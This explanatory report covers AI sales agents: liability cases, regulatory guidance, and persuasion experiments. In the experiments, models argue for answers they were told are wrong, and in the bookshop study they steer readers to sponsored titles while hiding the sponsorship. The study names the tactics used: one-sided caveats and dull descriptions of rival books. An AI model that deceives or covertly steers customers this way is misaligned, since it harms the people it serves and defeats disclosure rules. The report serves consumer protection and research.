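# Norms for AI sales agents that persuade customers in live conversation

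## What an AI sales agent is and who answers for it

An AI sales agent is a language model that talks with a customer, by text or voice, on behalf of a seller who gains if the customer buys. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write a fitting continuation of the text it is given. Older shop chatbots matched keywords to stock answers. An AI sales agent can ask what the customer needs, answer an objection that nobody scripted and recommend a product, and it can hold thousands of conversations at once. The deploying firm is the business that puts the agent in front of customers, whether it built the model or bought it from someone else.

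Human salespeople already work under rules, mostly of four kinds. Disclosure rules require sellers to tell customers certain facts, such as what the seller stands to gain. A suitability duty requires a seller to learn about the customer and recommend only what fits that customer's needs and means. Limits on pressure ban sales methods that impair free choice, such as false urgency or carrying on after a refusal. A cooling-off period lets the customer cancel within a fixed time after the sale without giving a reason.

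Lawmakers wrote these rules for human salespeople. Companies now use software to hold the same conversations, so they and their regulators must decide which rules should apply to AI sellers, which need changing first, and how to test whether the software follows them. The answers depend largely on how the systems work and who is liable when one breaks a rule.

### The main forms

The most familiar AI sales agent is the assistant on a retailer's own website. Yamada Denki, a Japanese home appliance chain, put a voice agent on its online store for a two-week public campaign, and about 30,000 people used it. According to PYMNTS's *AI Voice Agents Take Over the Retail Sales Floor*, avatarin built the agent on GPT-Realtime, an OpenAI model that handles speech, text and images in a single conversation. A shopper can mention a household of four and a small kitchen, and the agent asks further questions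 before it picks a refrigerator, taking its facts from product data. In a survey after the conversation, 92% of responses were positive. These figures come from OpenAI, which sells the model, and they don't include conversion, the share of visitors or chat users who go on to buy, book or leave their details. Customers also described the agent as easier to talk to than a human sales associate and felt able to speak candidly about their budgets, which lets the seller learn how much they have to spend.

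A telemarketing agent calls customers, introduces an offer, responds to objections and tries to get the customer to take a next step. *AI-Salesman* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built for this work and cites the high labour costs and staff turnover of telephone sales as the motive. The research covers the words of the call; a phone version also needs speech recognition and a synthetic voice. Sales professionals tested the system by playing clients, so the results don't come from live calls to the public.

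The hardest form of AI sales agent to recognise is a general assistant that carries sponsored products. People consult it on many subjects, and its operator earns money when certain products appear in the answers, but the conversation doesn't look like a sales pitch. In *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a paper for the European regulation think tank CERRE, Osnabrück law professor Christoph Busch writes mostly about agents that buy on a consumer's behalf. But Busch also warns that an agent run by a merchant has a built-in incentive to steer people to the merchant's own products, and that the consumer may not be able to see this happening. Busch would also treat an agent embedded in a marketplace differently from an independent one, because they raise different concerns.

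### How one is built

A deploying firm usually starts with a general language model. It writes instructions that the model receives before the conversation and that the customer never sees. It connects a product catalogue so that prices and features come from records rather than from the model's training. It may add tools that let the agent check stock, book a delivery or take a payment. It may also add an output filter, a separate program that checks each reply and blocks any that break a rule.

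AI-Salesman is a useful example because Zhang and colleagues publish so much detail about how it works. Their main experiment starts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, freely available model. Their training material was more than 8,000 real telephone sales dialogues and another 2,000 they generated by having language models play the seller and the customer.

The training works turn by turn. At each point in a dialogue the model writes several candidate replies, each with some written reasoning before it, and a program gives every candidate a reward. The program then compares the candidates with one another:

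advantage of a candidate = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Training shifts the model towards candidates with a positive advantage and away from the rest. The reward itself is a weighted sum of four terms. Three of them are simple: whether the reply has the right format, whether its length is close to that of the reply in the training dialogue, and whether it means much the same thing. The fourth concerns the reasoning, and is the sum of two log-probabilities:

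reasoning reward = log P(reasoning) + log P(expert's reply | reasoning)

A piece of reasoning scores well if the model rates it as fluent and if it makes the expert salesperson's actual reply likely under the model. The standard is therefore what a good salesperson said at that moment. The score doesn't measure whether the customer ended up with something useful or whether the reply followed the firm's rules of conduct, so a model that learns this way can pick up the experts' bad habits along with the good ones.

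Zhang and colleagues built the script library from past calls with high conversion rates. They had the language model GPT-4 extract the persuasive passages, then grouped similar passages and reduced each group to a template with blanks. During a call, a second small model predicts which stage the conversation has reached. The system fetches the template for that stage, fills the blanks from the customer's profile and adds the result to the instructions. A fixed list of permitted moves stops the system from, for example, jumping straight from the greeting to the close.

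Zhang and colleagues also print a complete set of instructions from the simulated calls they used as training data. The model plays a "professional, patient" senior sales consultant. It receives the prices and conditions of two promotions, along with a profile of the customer. He or she owns a new Italian restaurant called The Corner Bistro, signed up 15 days ago and has recently spent $5 on advertising. The profile also has a line for the customer's "pain point", which in this case is the number of competitors nearby. The instructions end with guardrails that tell the model not to invent features or prices, to offer to find out when it doesn't know something, and "Do not be pushy." The customer in this example is a business buying advertising, but a firm could use the same format to sell a loan to a household.

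The paper describes no separate output filter. The rule against pushiness is one sentence in a long prompt, and it works only if the model follows it.

GPT-4 scored replies from 1 to 10, and the average rose from 5.46 for the untrained model to 6.49 for the full system. Thirty sales professionals preferred the full system's replies in 88.5% of comparisons, but they were judging persuasiveness and professionalism, which are a seller's criteria. The lowest of the full system's 42 detailed scores, 4.65, was for factual correctness when handling objections. This is a small model, and stronger ones should do better with facts. The low score is still a concern, because a false reassurance is most likely to sway a customer who is hesitating.

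### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Nearly everyone agrees that a seller may try to persuade. The rules are meant to separate persuasion from two other kinds of influence, and the example of the shopper with the small kitchen can illustrate all three.

A sales agent persuades by giving reasons and accurate information, such as "This one is 60 centimetres wide, so it fits the gap you measured." It manipulates by deceiving customers, exploiting a weakness or bypassing their reasoning, for example by saying "Someone else has this in their basket, and it's our last one" when the warehouse holds forty. It coerces by making a threat that leaves the customer no acceptable way to refuse, such as "If you don't take the extended warranty, we'll cancel the fridge you've already paid for."

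Coercion is fairly easy to spot in a transcript, but manipulation often isn't. Telling a customer that only one refrigerator is left gives them useful information if it's true, but nobody can tell whether it is without the stock records. The "pain point" in the restaurant owner's profile is similarly ambiguous. An agent can use it to choose the offer that addresses the owner's actual problem, or to exploit the owner's fear of going out of business until they pay. The instructions could be word for word identical in both cases.

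### Who answers for the agent

Air Canada once argued that a company is not liable for what its chatbot tells people. The case began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date on the ticket, even after travelling. The airline's policy, explained on another page of the site, did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused him the reduction.

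In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, read the airline's defence as suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. He also held that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for flights that should have cost C$979.48, and the tribunal awarded him the difference of C$650.88, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees.

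Lawyers have given the ruling a mixed reception. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot*, treats it as a modest step beyond older cases about pre-programmed machines. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Hedley has a point, because the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires the claimant to show that the company was careless. Air Canada offered no information about how its chatbot worked, so the tribunal could easily find it careless. A firm that could prove it had tested its agent thoroughly might have a defence if the agent still made up something false.

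That defence is much weaker under British guidance. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in the UK, published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* on 9 March 2026. It states that the same rules apply whether a customer deals with a person or an AI agent, and that a business is responsible for its agent's actions as it is for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

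The guidance creates no new duties but applies existing statutes, chiefly the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, to AI agents. One of the CMA's worked examples resembles the assistant with sponsored products. In it, a comparison service's agent asks customers about their preferences and recommends the cheapest matching deal. The operator must make clear how much of the market the agent searched, how it ranks the results and what links the operator has with suppliers. The CMA also expects firms to test their agents before use and monitor them afterwards to help them stay within the law, but careful testing does not excuse a breach.

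The employee comparison also indicates whom a customer can hold responsible when several companies are behind an agent. In the Yamada Denki case, OpenAI made the model, avatarin made the agent and the retailer put it in front of shoppers. Under the British approach, a shopper misled by such an agent could hold the retailer responsible without pursuing the other two companies. The retailer could then take the matter up with its suppliers, and the CMA suggests that firms go through the guidance with suppliers when buying from them.

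Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices unfair and deceptive business conduct, reached a similar conclusion through a different comparison, likening AI agents to tools. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he said that "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody would ask what to do about the tool (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) reports that he also objected to talk of agents that "break loose". He said that where companies had described systems acting beyond human control, the audit trails later showed that the systems were carrying out someone's instructions. Ferguson was discussing a run of security incidents at AI developers rather than sales, and a speech does not bind anyone. But Hennis extends the point to other businesses,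 concluding that when a firm deploys an agent, the person who gave the instruction is often on the firm's own staff.

The FTC's treatment of toolmakers fits this view. In 2024 it imposed an order on Rytr, which sells an AI writing service, because subscribers could use the service to produce fake reviews. Ferguson dissented at the time, and the agency set the order aside on 22 December 2025. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reads the decision as a sign that the FTC will not restrict AI tools broadly just because somebody could misuse them. For sales agents, this suggests that responsibility lies with the firm that writes the sales instructions rather than the maker of a general model. It is less clear whether a vendor that sells a finished agent with a script library would be responsible.

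New American rules look unlikely for now. The FTC's consumer protection director said in early 2026 that there was "no appetite" for AI rulemaking (Bloomberg Law, *FTC to Avoid AI Regs Focus on Kids Privacy Sparing Rulemaking*, 2026). In April, FTC Chair Ferguson told lawmakers that the agency would use its existing powers against AI-related deception but should not become an overall regulator of the technology (Koenig, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*, 2026). The FTC (2026) did invite comments until 31 July on a related proposed policy statement, under which AI companies that distort their systems' answers for undisclosed ideological ends could be deceiving consumers. The reasoning is that users expect accuracy and the company has quietly put another aim first. This would seem to cover undisclosed commercial steering just as well, but the FTC wrote the proposal about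 ideology and has not drawn that conclusion.

The European Union's AI Act, as Hennis explains, places some duties on the provider, who develops a system, and others on the deployer, who uses it. A revised Product Liability Directive makes software producers liable without proof of fault for products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It covers injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. Being talked into a bad purchase is none of these, so the directive will rarely help with the harm that sales rules are meant to prevent.

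### Should the same rules apply to people and machines?

Equal treatment of human and AI sales agents prevents a loophole. If the rules for software were lighter, a firm could avoid a suitability duty or a ban on false urgency by replacing its sales staff with software, and the firms most eager to avoid these rules would switch first. Equal treatment also needs no new law, so a regulator can act on a complaint today without waiting for a legislature to define an AI agent and later revise the definition. Ferguson adds a political reason for patience, which is that if new powers do become necessary, lawmakers should not listen only to incumbent companies about how to regulate those companies. Equal treatment is also simple for customers, who have the same rights whether they dealt with a person or with software.

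A human seller, however, gets tired, forgets things and serves one customer at a time. Nobody had to write these limits into the rules, because every seller had them.

Human salespeople get tired, and a half hour spent on a reluctant customer is a half hour lost with a more promising one, so most give up fairly soon. Software doesn't tire, and running it for another half hour costs very little. It can also contact the customer again the next day in the same friendly tone. People also forget what customers tell them. Moffatt told a chatbot about a bereavement on the day it happened. A human clerk would probably have forgotten within weeks, but a firm can store that detail in a customer profile and use it in every later conversation.

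Yamada Denki's AI sales agent was used by 30,000 people in two weeks. A sales associate who spoke to 40 customers a day would need 750 working days, or around three years, to reach as many. If one misleading line in such an agent's instructions deceived a tenth of them, 3,000 people would have a grievance within two weeks. The CMA partly acknowledges this risk when it tells firms that speed is especially important if a faulty agent deals with large numbers of people or with vulnerable customers. But a firm can also correct an agent faster than it can retrain a sales team, because correcting one prompt in an afternoon changes every later conversation.

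Busch makes a parallel argument about software that buys. Lawmakers wrote EU consumer law on the assumption that a human decides to buy, and they designed its disclosure rules around the limits of human attention. Those rules no longer fit when software does the buying. The problem is smaller when software does the selling, because the customer is still human, but rules can depend on unstated assumptions there too. Rules about intent are an example. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the law professor Paul Ohm argued to a US Senate subcommittee that hacking laws fit autonomous agents badly because they require a person to have acted intentionally. Any sales rule that depends on what the seller knew or meant would have the same problem.

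Ferguson's comparison with a tool is weaker here than the CMA's comparison with an employee. The tool comparison works well when someone told the agent to do the wrong thing. But if an agent like AI-Salesman badgered a restaurant owner into buying, the audit trail would show an instruction not to be pushy. The pressure would have come from templates that a program extracted from successful calls, or from habits the model picked up in training, not from an employee's instruction. An employer generally answers for a salesperson who ignores the staff handbook, and the CMA's rule applies the same principle to software.

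It seems right, then, to hold the deploying firm liable for its AI sales agent as it would be for a human employee. The objections give no reason to excuse the firm, but they do bear on whether the rules it must follow are strict enough, or even well aimed, when the seller has endless patience and a perfect memory. That depends largely on how much such a seller can influence people's choices.

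## Persuasion experiments on politics and quiz answers

The largest experiments on how language models persuade people deal with politics rather than shopping. Researchers can run thousands of these conversations and change one feature of the model at a time, which would be hard in a working shop.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran three such experiments with 76,977 UK adults. They instructed 19 language models to argue for positions on 707 political issues and collected more than 91,000 persuasive conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model for two to ten turns, and then rated the statement again. They could leave after two turns and still collect their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers measured persuasion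 like this:

persuasive effect = average final rating after a persuasive conversation − average final rating in a control group that had none

An effect of 10 therefore means that people ended up 10 points closer to the model's side than they would otherwise have been.

Conversation persuaded people more than a single message did. People who only read a 200-word message from GPT-4.5 moved by 6.9 points, and people who talked with the same model moved 3.6 points further. A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

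### What made the models persuasive

Larger models were modestly more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in the computation used in initial training adding 1.59 points. Later training could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o with the same estimated size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI trained them differently after that first stage.

The researchers also tried two ways of training models to persuade. They first had models imitate a selection of the most persuasive dialogues from the first experiment, which made no measurable difference. Then they used a reward model, a separate program trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift someone's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one predicted to shift opinion the most. This worked well on freely available models and less well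 on commercial ones. It made a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, roughly as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o.

The researchers compared eight prompts, including a basic one that only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. The most effective prompt told it to supply facts and evidence. Moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's values, did worse than the basic prompt. So did deep canvassing, in which the persuader encourages people to talk about their own experiences.

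| Change to the system | Points added | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in initial training | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| Reward model, freely available models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Personal information about the listener | 0.43 | 8.5 |

The reward model should interest regulators of sellers because a firm that records which chats end in a purchase has the data to reward its AI agent directly for sales. AI-Salesman instead learned to imitate expert salespeople's replies. If the political results also apply to sales, rewarding sales would work better than imitating good salespeople, and a small, cheap model would be enough.

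### More facts, and more false ones

Most of the successful changes led the model to make more factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in effect between the experimental conditions.

A model with web search checked 466,769 of these claims, and on a sample its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the most persuasive set-ups were less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimate that a system with every persuasive feature would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

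The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers explicitly told one model to make things up, it produced slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of pushing a model to produce many supporting facts quickly.

An agent can therefore mislead customers even if nobody told it to. A regulator who read the instruction "Give the customer plenty of reasons to buy" would find nothing wrong with it. Giving the agent a product catalogue should help it get facts such as a refrigerator's width right, but should help less with claims about how long the refrigerator will last or how it compares with a rival's. The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so the error rates are probably out of date, but the trade-off could persist in better models if firms train them only to convince.

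### A quiz with paid persuaders

In politics it is often unclear whether a persuaded person is better or worse off. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using a quiz in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (an earlier version listed Philipp Schoenegger as first author). The 888 quiz takers each answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted during the quiz with a human persuader or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly told the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for. Those who chatted knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

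People who worked alone got 70.2% of the answers right. When the persuader argued for the right answer, accuracy rose to 78.0% with a human and 82.4% with Claude. When the persuader argued for the wrong one, it fell to 62.4% with a human and 55.1% with Claude. Claude's false arguments lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points, roughly twice as much as those of the paid humans. Anthropic's safety training did not stop the model from arguing for answers it had been told were wrong.

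In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, was not significantly more persuasive than people overall, but it was better at deceiving. Quiz takers went along with 34.7% of its wrong answers, compared with 28.2% of the humans'. The human figures came from the first experiment, so this comparison is weaker.

Claude's lead over the human persuaders also shrank during the quiz. It started at about 13 points and fell by about one point with each question, mainly because people grew more resistant when Claude argued for wrong answers. People who had confidently kept a right answer despite Claude's arguments trusted it less from then on, but this did not happen with human persuaders.

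That is more reassuring for repeated dealings with the same agent, such as a weekly grocery order, than for buying a refrigerator or taking out a loan. In those cases the customer decides once, at the point where the model's lead was greatest, and may not find out for years that the advice was bad.

### Does it help to know the listener?

An AI sales agent often has a profile of the customer, and many warnings about persuasive AI concern the use of such profiles to personalise messages. Early results seemed to support these warnings. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages to suit people's psychological traits and found them effective in consumer marketing, political appeals and health communication.

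Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested personalisation in live debates. Their 900 American participants debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms, with timed stages for opening, rebuttal and conclusion. The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4. In half the conditions, the opponent was told the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

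When GPT-4 had the six facts, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than with an ordinary human opponent. Without the facts, the odds were 21.9% higher, a difference that could have been due to chance. Human debaters got no measurable benefit from the same facts.

The article originally reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal information than without it. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged a calculation error in an *Author Correction*. The corrected estimate is that personal information raised the odds by 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. The data are therefore compatible with either a large benefit from personalisation or none.

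Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No version they tried added more than a point, even when the model had the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it.

The gap between the two studies is smaller than it looks. The well-known 81.2% comes from comparing a person with a GPT-4 that had a profile of its opponent, so it combines the effect of the profile with any advantage GPT-4 had without it. A simpler analysis by Salvi and colleagues puts that combined advantage at 0.36 on their five-point scale, or about 9 points out of 100. Hackenburg's figure comes from comparing a model that has a profile with one that doesn't. The debate experiment had only 150 debates for each type of opponent, too few to measure an effect as small as Hackenburg's precisely.

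The format may also have contributed. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences per stage, and they suspect that the profile influenced which issues it raised rather than how it wrote. Knowing the listener could help a model choose its best argument when it has room for only two sentences, but a model that can make 25 claims will probably include that argument anyway.

On the present evidence, personalised wording adds little. But the models in these experiments had to defend a fixed position and could adapt only their arguments, whereas a seller can also change the product, the price and the timing of the offer. A seller who knows a customer's budget, for example, can use it to decide which refrigerator to recommend as well as how to praise it. The political experiments didn't test this use of personal information, which may well matter more than wording.

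### Facts, confidence and open manipulation

*LLMs as Scalable Tools for Interactive Consumer Behavior Experiments* describes two experiments in which models tried to change people's views on iPhones and Android phones, eating meat, and shopping at Amazon or Walmart. The conversations changed both stated attitudes and actual choices. Factual appeals were particularly effective, while openly manipulative ones, such as appeals to what everyone else thinks, were less effective. People resisted when they felt the AI was manipulating them, and those who already trusted AI were easier to persuade.

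A factual appeal can be one-sided or false, as the political experiments showed, so this result doesn't show that honesty sells best. And if manipulation fails because people notice it, a subtler version might succeed.

Sounding confident may be one of the subtler ways AI persuades people. Liu and colleagues looked for features of Claude's writing that could explain its lead over humans. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the humans, but its use of absolute words such as "completely" and "totally" held up best as an explanation. This evidence comes from word counts, so it is only suggestive. If it is right, though, the danger is an agent that sounds more certain than it should, which a list of banned sales tricks would not catch.

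Models also seem to use reasons more than pressure when nobody tells them how to behave. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, simulated everyday conversations with five models and labelled the persuasive techniques in each reply. Appeals to logic appeared in 68.9% of the models' replies and in 22.6% of popular human comments on Reddit about the same topics. The human comments relied more on negative emotion and personal testimony, and sometimes used threats or time pressure, which were rare or absent in the models' replies. The study did not measure whether these techniques work, and its categories are so broad that even encouraging someone counts as persuasion. A firm deploying a model can also override these tendencies with a line in the prompt.

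### Are the machines better than people?

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants, including the quiz and the GPT-4 debates. On average, the models were 0.02 standard deviations more persuasive than people, which is practically nothing. But this average is weak evidence about how well a current model persuades in a live chat. Results varied between studies far more than chance would explain, and over half of the comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and some of the models were as old as GPT-3.

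In newer experiments, chatbots have been more persuasive than human advocates. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), conversations with chatbots moved opinions by 0.203 scale points, compared with 0.135 for videos of a human advocate. The videos lasted no more than a minute and weren't interactive, so the format may account for much of the gap.

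In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made the contest fairer by having human persuaders hold the same kind of text conversation as the models and compete for prizes of up to £1,000. The models beat ordinary online workers by 8.2 points on the 100-point scale and the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6. They also beat elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6, although the debaters had helped choose the topics and had spent about eight paid hours on research. Some of the debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, but it still beat them by 4.1 points.

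The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the coached debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to replies of similar length and speed, it lost its lead and did exactly as well as the debaters.

Text sales agents may need closer watching than voice agents. A text agent can overwhelm a hesitant customer with reasons, while a voice agent has to say them aloud. At an ordinary speaking pace, 294 words take about two minutes, by which time many customers would have interrupted. The advantage may therefore be much smaller on the telephone, though these experiments tested only text. The results also suggest limiting how much a sales agent may write at once, an unusual rule that would be easy to check. But such a limit would also cut useful information, and a customer comparing mortgages may want a long answer.

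### From opinions to purchases

A seller needs a customer to act, and changing the customer's opinion may not be enough. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with a persuasive model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

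But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. Telling the AI to supply facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, yet it came last of eight strategies for getting people to sign, with a gain of 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how to act gained 21.2 points, working up from small commitments to larger ones gained 20.6, and combining all the strategies gained 23.7. The researchers compared only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could have missed a moderate link between opinions and actions. The consumer study also found that facts worked for choices too. Still, the methods that did best on petitions resemble the way a salesperson closes a deal, and a test that measured only opinions would have underrated them.

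The same experiments changed opinions mainly among people who didn't yet support the cause, and prompted action mainly among people who already did. Someone who opens a chat on a retailer's website is usually already somewhat interested, so the political experiments on attitudes could understate what a sales agent can achieve.

Differences in attention suggest the opposite, because the participants were paid to take surveys, while a shopper can close the window at any moment. A system that persuades by piling up facts may lose people who aren't being paid to stay. The problem is probably worst for a telemarketing agent, which calls people who never asked to talk, and mildest for an assistant that customers consult for help.

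Participants lost no money by changing their rating of a political statement, and the quiz takers stood to lose only part of a small bonus. The expert study also compared the AI with professional fundraisers, and the AI was more than three times as effective at raising real donations to Save the Children, so its influence extends to money. But a donation is a single gift to a cause that most people respect. None of the participants risked a loan they couldn't repay or a contract they couldn't leave, and people may resist much harder when a mistake would be that expensive.

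## A bookshop chatbot told to promote sponsored titles

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (early 2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested an AI sales agent in a setting much closer to a shop. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks to choose one to receive after the study. The catalogue held 5,495 Kindle titles, averaging $7.40, from readers' lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s.

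The software marked a random fifth of the books each reader saw as sponsored, although no publisher had paid for anything. Sponsored books were therefore no better or worse on average than the others, and readers who chose at random would have picked one about 20% of the time. Readers used one of five versions of the shop:

- Search with placement: an ordinary search page, with sponsored books at the top of each page of results.
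- Chat with placement: a chatbot that showed five books at a time, the sponsored one first, with the catalogue's own descriptions.
- Chat with persuasion: the same display, but the chatbot wrote the descriptions. Its instructions were to steer readers strongly towards the sponsored book and never mention the sponsorship.
- Persuasion with a label: a persuading chatbot again, but readers got a warning that it would promote some books, and those books carried a "Sponsored" label.
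- Concealed persuasion: a chatbot that had to steer readers without letting them notice.

The chatbots ran on five models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection accuracy | Kept the book over $1 | Change after learning of the promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search with placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
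| Chat with placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 points |
| Persuasion with a label | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 points |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 points |

Placement alone had little effect. The search result is not statistically distinguishable from the 20% expected by chance, and the 4.4-point gap between search and chat could easily be chance too. This makes sense because a reader can look at all five of the chatbot's books in a minute, and if the descriptions are neutral, the first book has little advantage over the fourth.

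Telling the model to persuade had a far larger effect. The share of readers choosing a sponsored book rose by 34.4 points, although the screen looked the same as in the chat with placement. Without that instruction, the chat window gave the seller almost no extra influence.

The share ranged from 47.6% with GPT-5.2 to 67.9% with Claude Opus 4.5. With only about 80 readers per model, these differences were not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The researchers also told the models that participants had agreed to be deceived, which may have made the models more willing to cooperate. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what the models can do than of how readily they would do it for a real shop.

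### How the models sold the books

To find out how the models persuaded people, two researchers read samples of the conversations and drew up a list of 11 strategies. Three newer language models then labelled all 1,207 persuasive conversations, and a strategy counted only if all three agreed that it was present. For each strategy, the researchers calculated:

difference = share of sponsored descriptions that used it − share of other descriptions that used it

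Since chance decided which books were sponsored, a consistent difference must come from the instructions and not from the books.

In the chat with persuasion, the models used superlatives and emotional language 96 points more often for sponsored books than for unsponsored ones. They tied sponsored books to the reader's tastes 65 points more often, made unverifiable flattering claims about their reception 43 points more often, and cited their popularity 33 points more often. Demonstrably false praise was rare, with a difference of only 3 points. The models also attached caveats and warnings to unsponsored books 55 points more often and gave them flat, perfunctory descriptions 42 points more often.

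Talking down the alternatives seems to have worked best. Conversations were an estimated 20.9 percentage points more likely to end with a sponsored choice when the model used caveats completely one-sidedly than when it applied them equally to sponsored and other books. The estimated difference was 18.9 points for flat descriptions and 11.8 for appeals to the reader's tastes. Praise showed no such link, but the model praised nearly every sponsored book, which left little variation to measure.

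Luck could explain part of these correlations. Suppose a reader asks for a slow-burning romance and the software happens to mark the best match as sponsored. The model can truthfully say that this book suits the reader and the other four don't quite, and the reader would probably have chosen it anyway. So the 11.8 points for personal appeals don't contradict the political experiments, in which personalised wording added little.

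Even so, the coding results are hard for a regulator to act on, because consumer law works best against false statements and these models rarely relied on them. A caveat about a rival book is usually a matter of opinion, and a dull description contains nothing to object to. The bias could pass for taste in a single transcript, and it becomes obvious only when someone compares how the agent treats sponsored and unsponsored products over many conversations.

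### The price of hiding it

The chatbot told to conceal that it was steering customers sold fewer sponsored books than the version without that instruction (40.7% against 61.2%). Both versions kept the sponsorship secret, so the difference comes from the instruction to be subtle.

To avoid looking biased, the models had to describe the unsponsored books properly, and more readers chose those books. The gap between sponsored and unsponsored books shrank from 42 points to 8 for flat descriptions, and from 65 to 33 for personal appeals. Descriptions of sponsored books had been 67 words longer than the others and were now 29 words longer. Together, the strategies and writing style statistically account for more than 90% of the drop in the persuasive effect.

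A firm might still prefer the subtle version. It added 13.8 points to the chat with placement, compared with 34.4 for open persuasion, but readers reported bias about as rarely as when the chatbot wasn't persuading. Regulators who acted only on complaints would give firms a reason to choose this design.

### Noticing, and the "Sponsored" label

After choosing, readers said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations and, if so, which books the shop had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, with a score of zero for anyone who had noticed no bias. It was 17.9% in the chat with persuasion, mostly because few readers noticed any bias. The 22.3% who did were usually right about which books were favoured, with an average accuracy of 80.1%.

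Customer surveys wouldn't have revealed the steering either. On a five-point scale, readers rated their experience at 4.16 whether the chatbot persuaded them or only placed the sponsored book first, and they rated search at 3.85. So the 92% positive response to Yamada Denki's voice agent doesn't show whether it steered anyone.

Participants noticed the steering more often in an earlier, simpler experiment. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) told a GPT-4 shopping assistant to steer participants towards one of two products in a hypothetical purchase, without lying. About 61% of participants realised that it was trying to influence them, perhaps because a preference is easier to spot between two products than among five. But about 36% would have switched products if the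 assistant had steered the other way. The effect was significant even among those who had noticed, though somewhat weaker than among those who hadn't.

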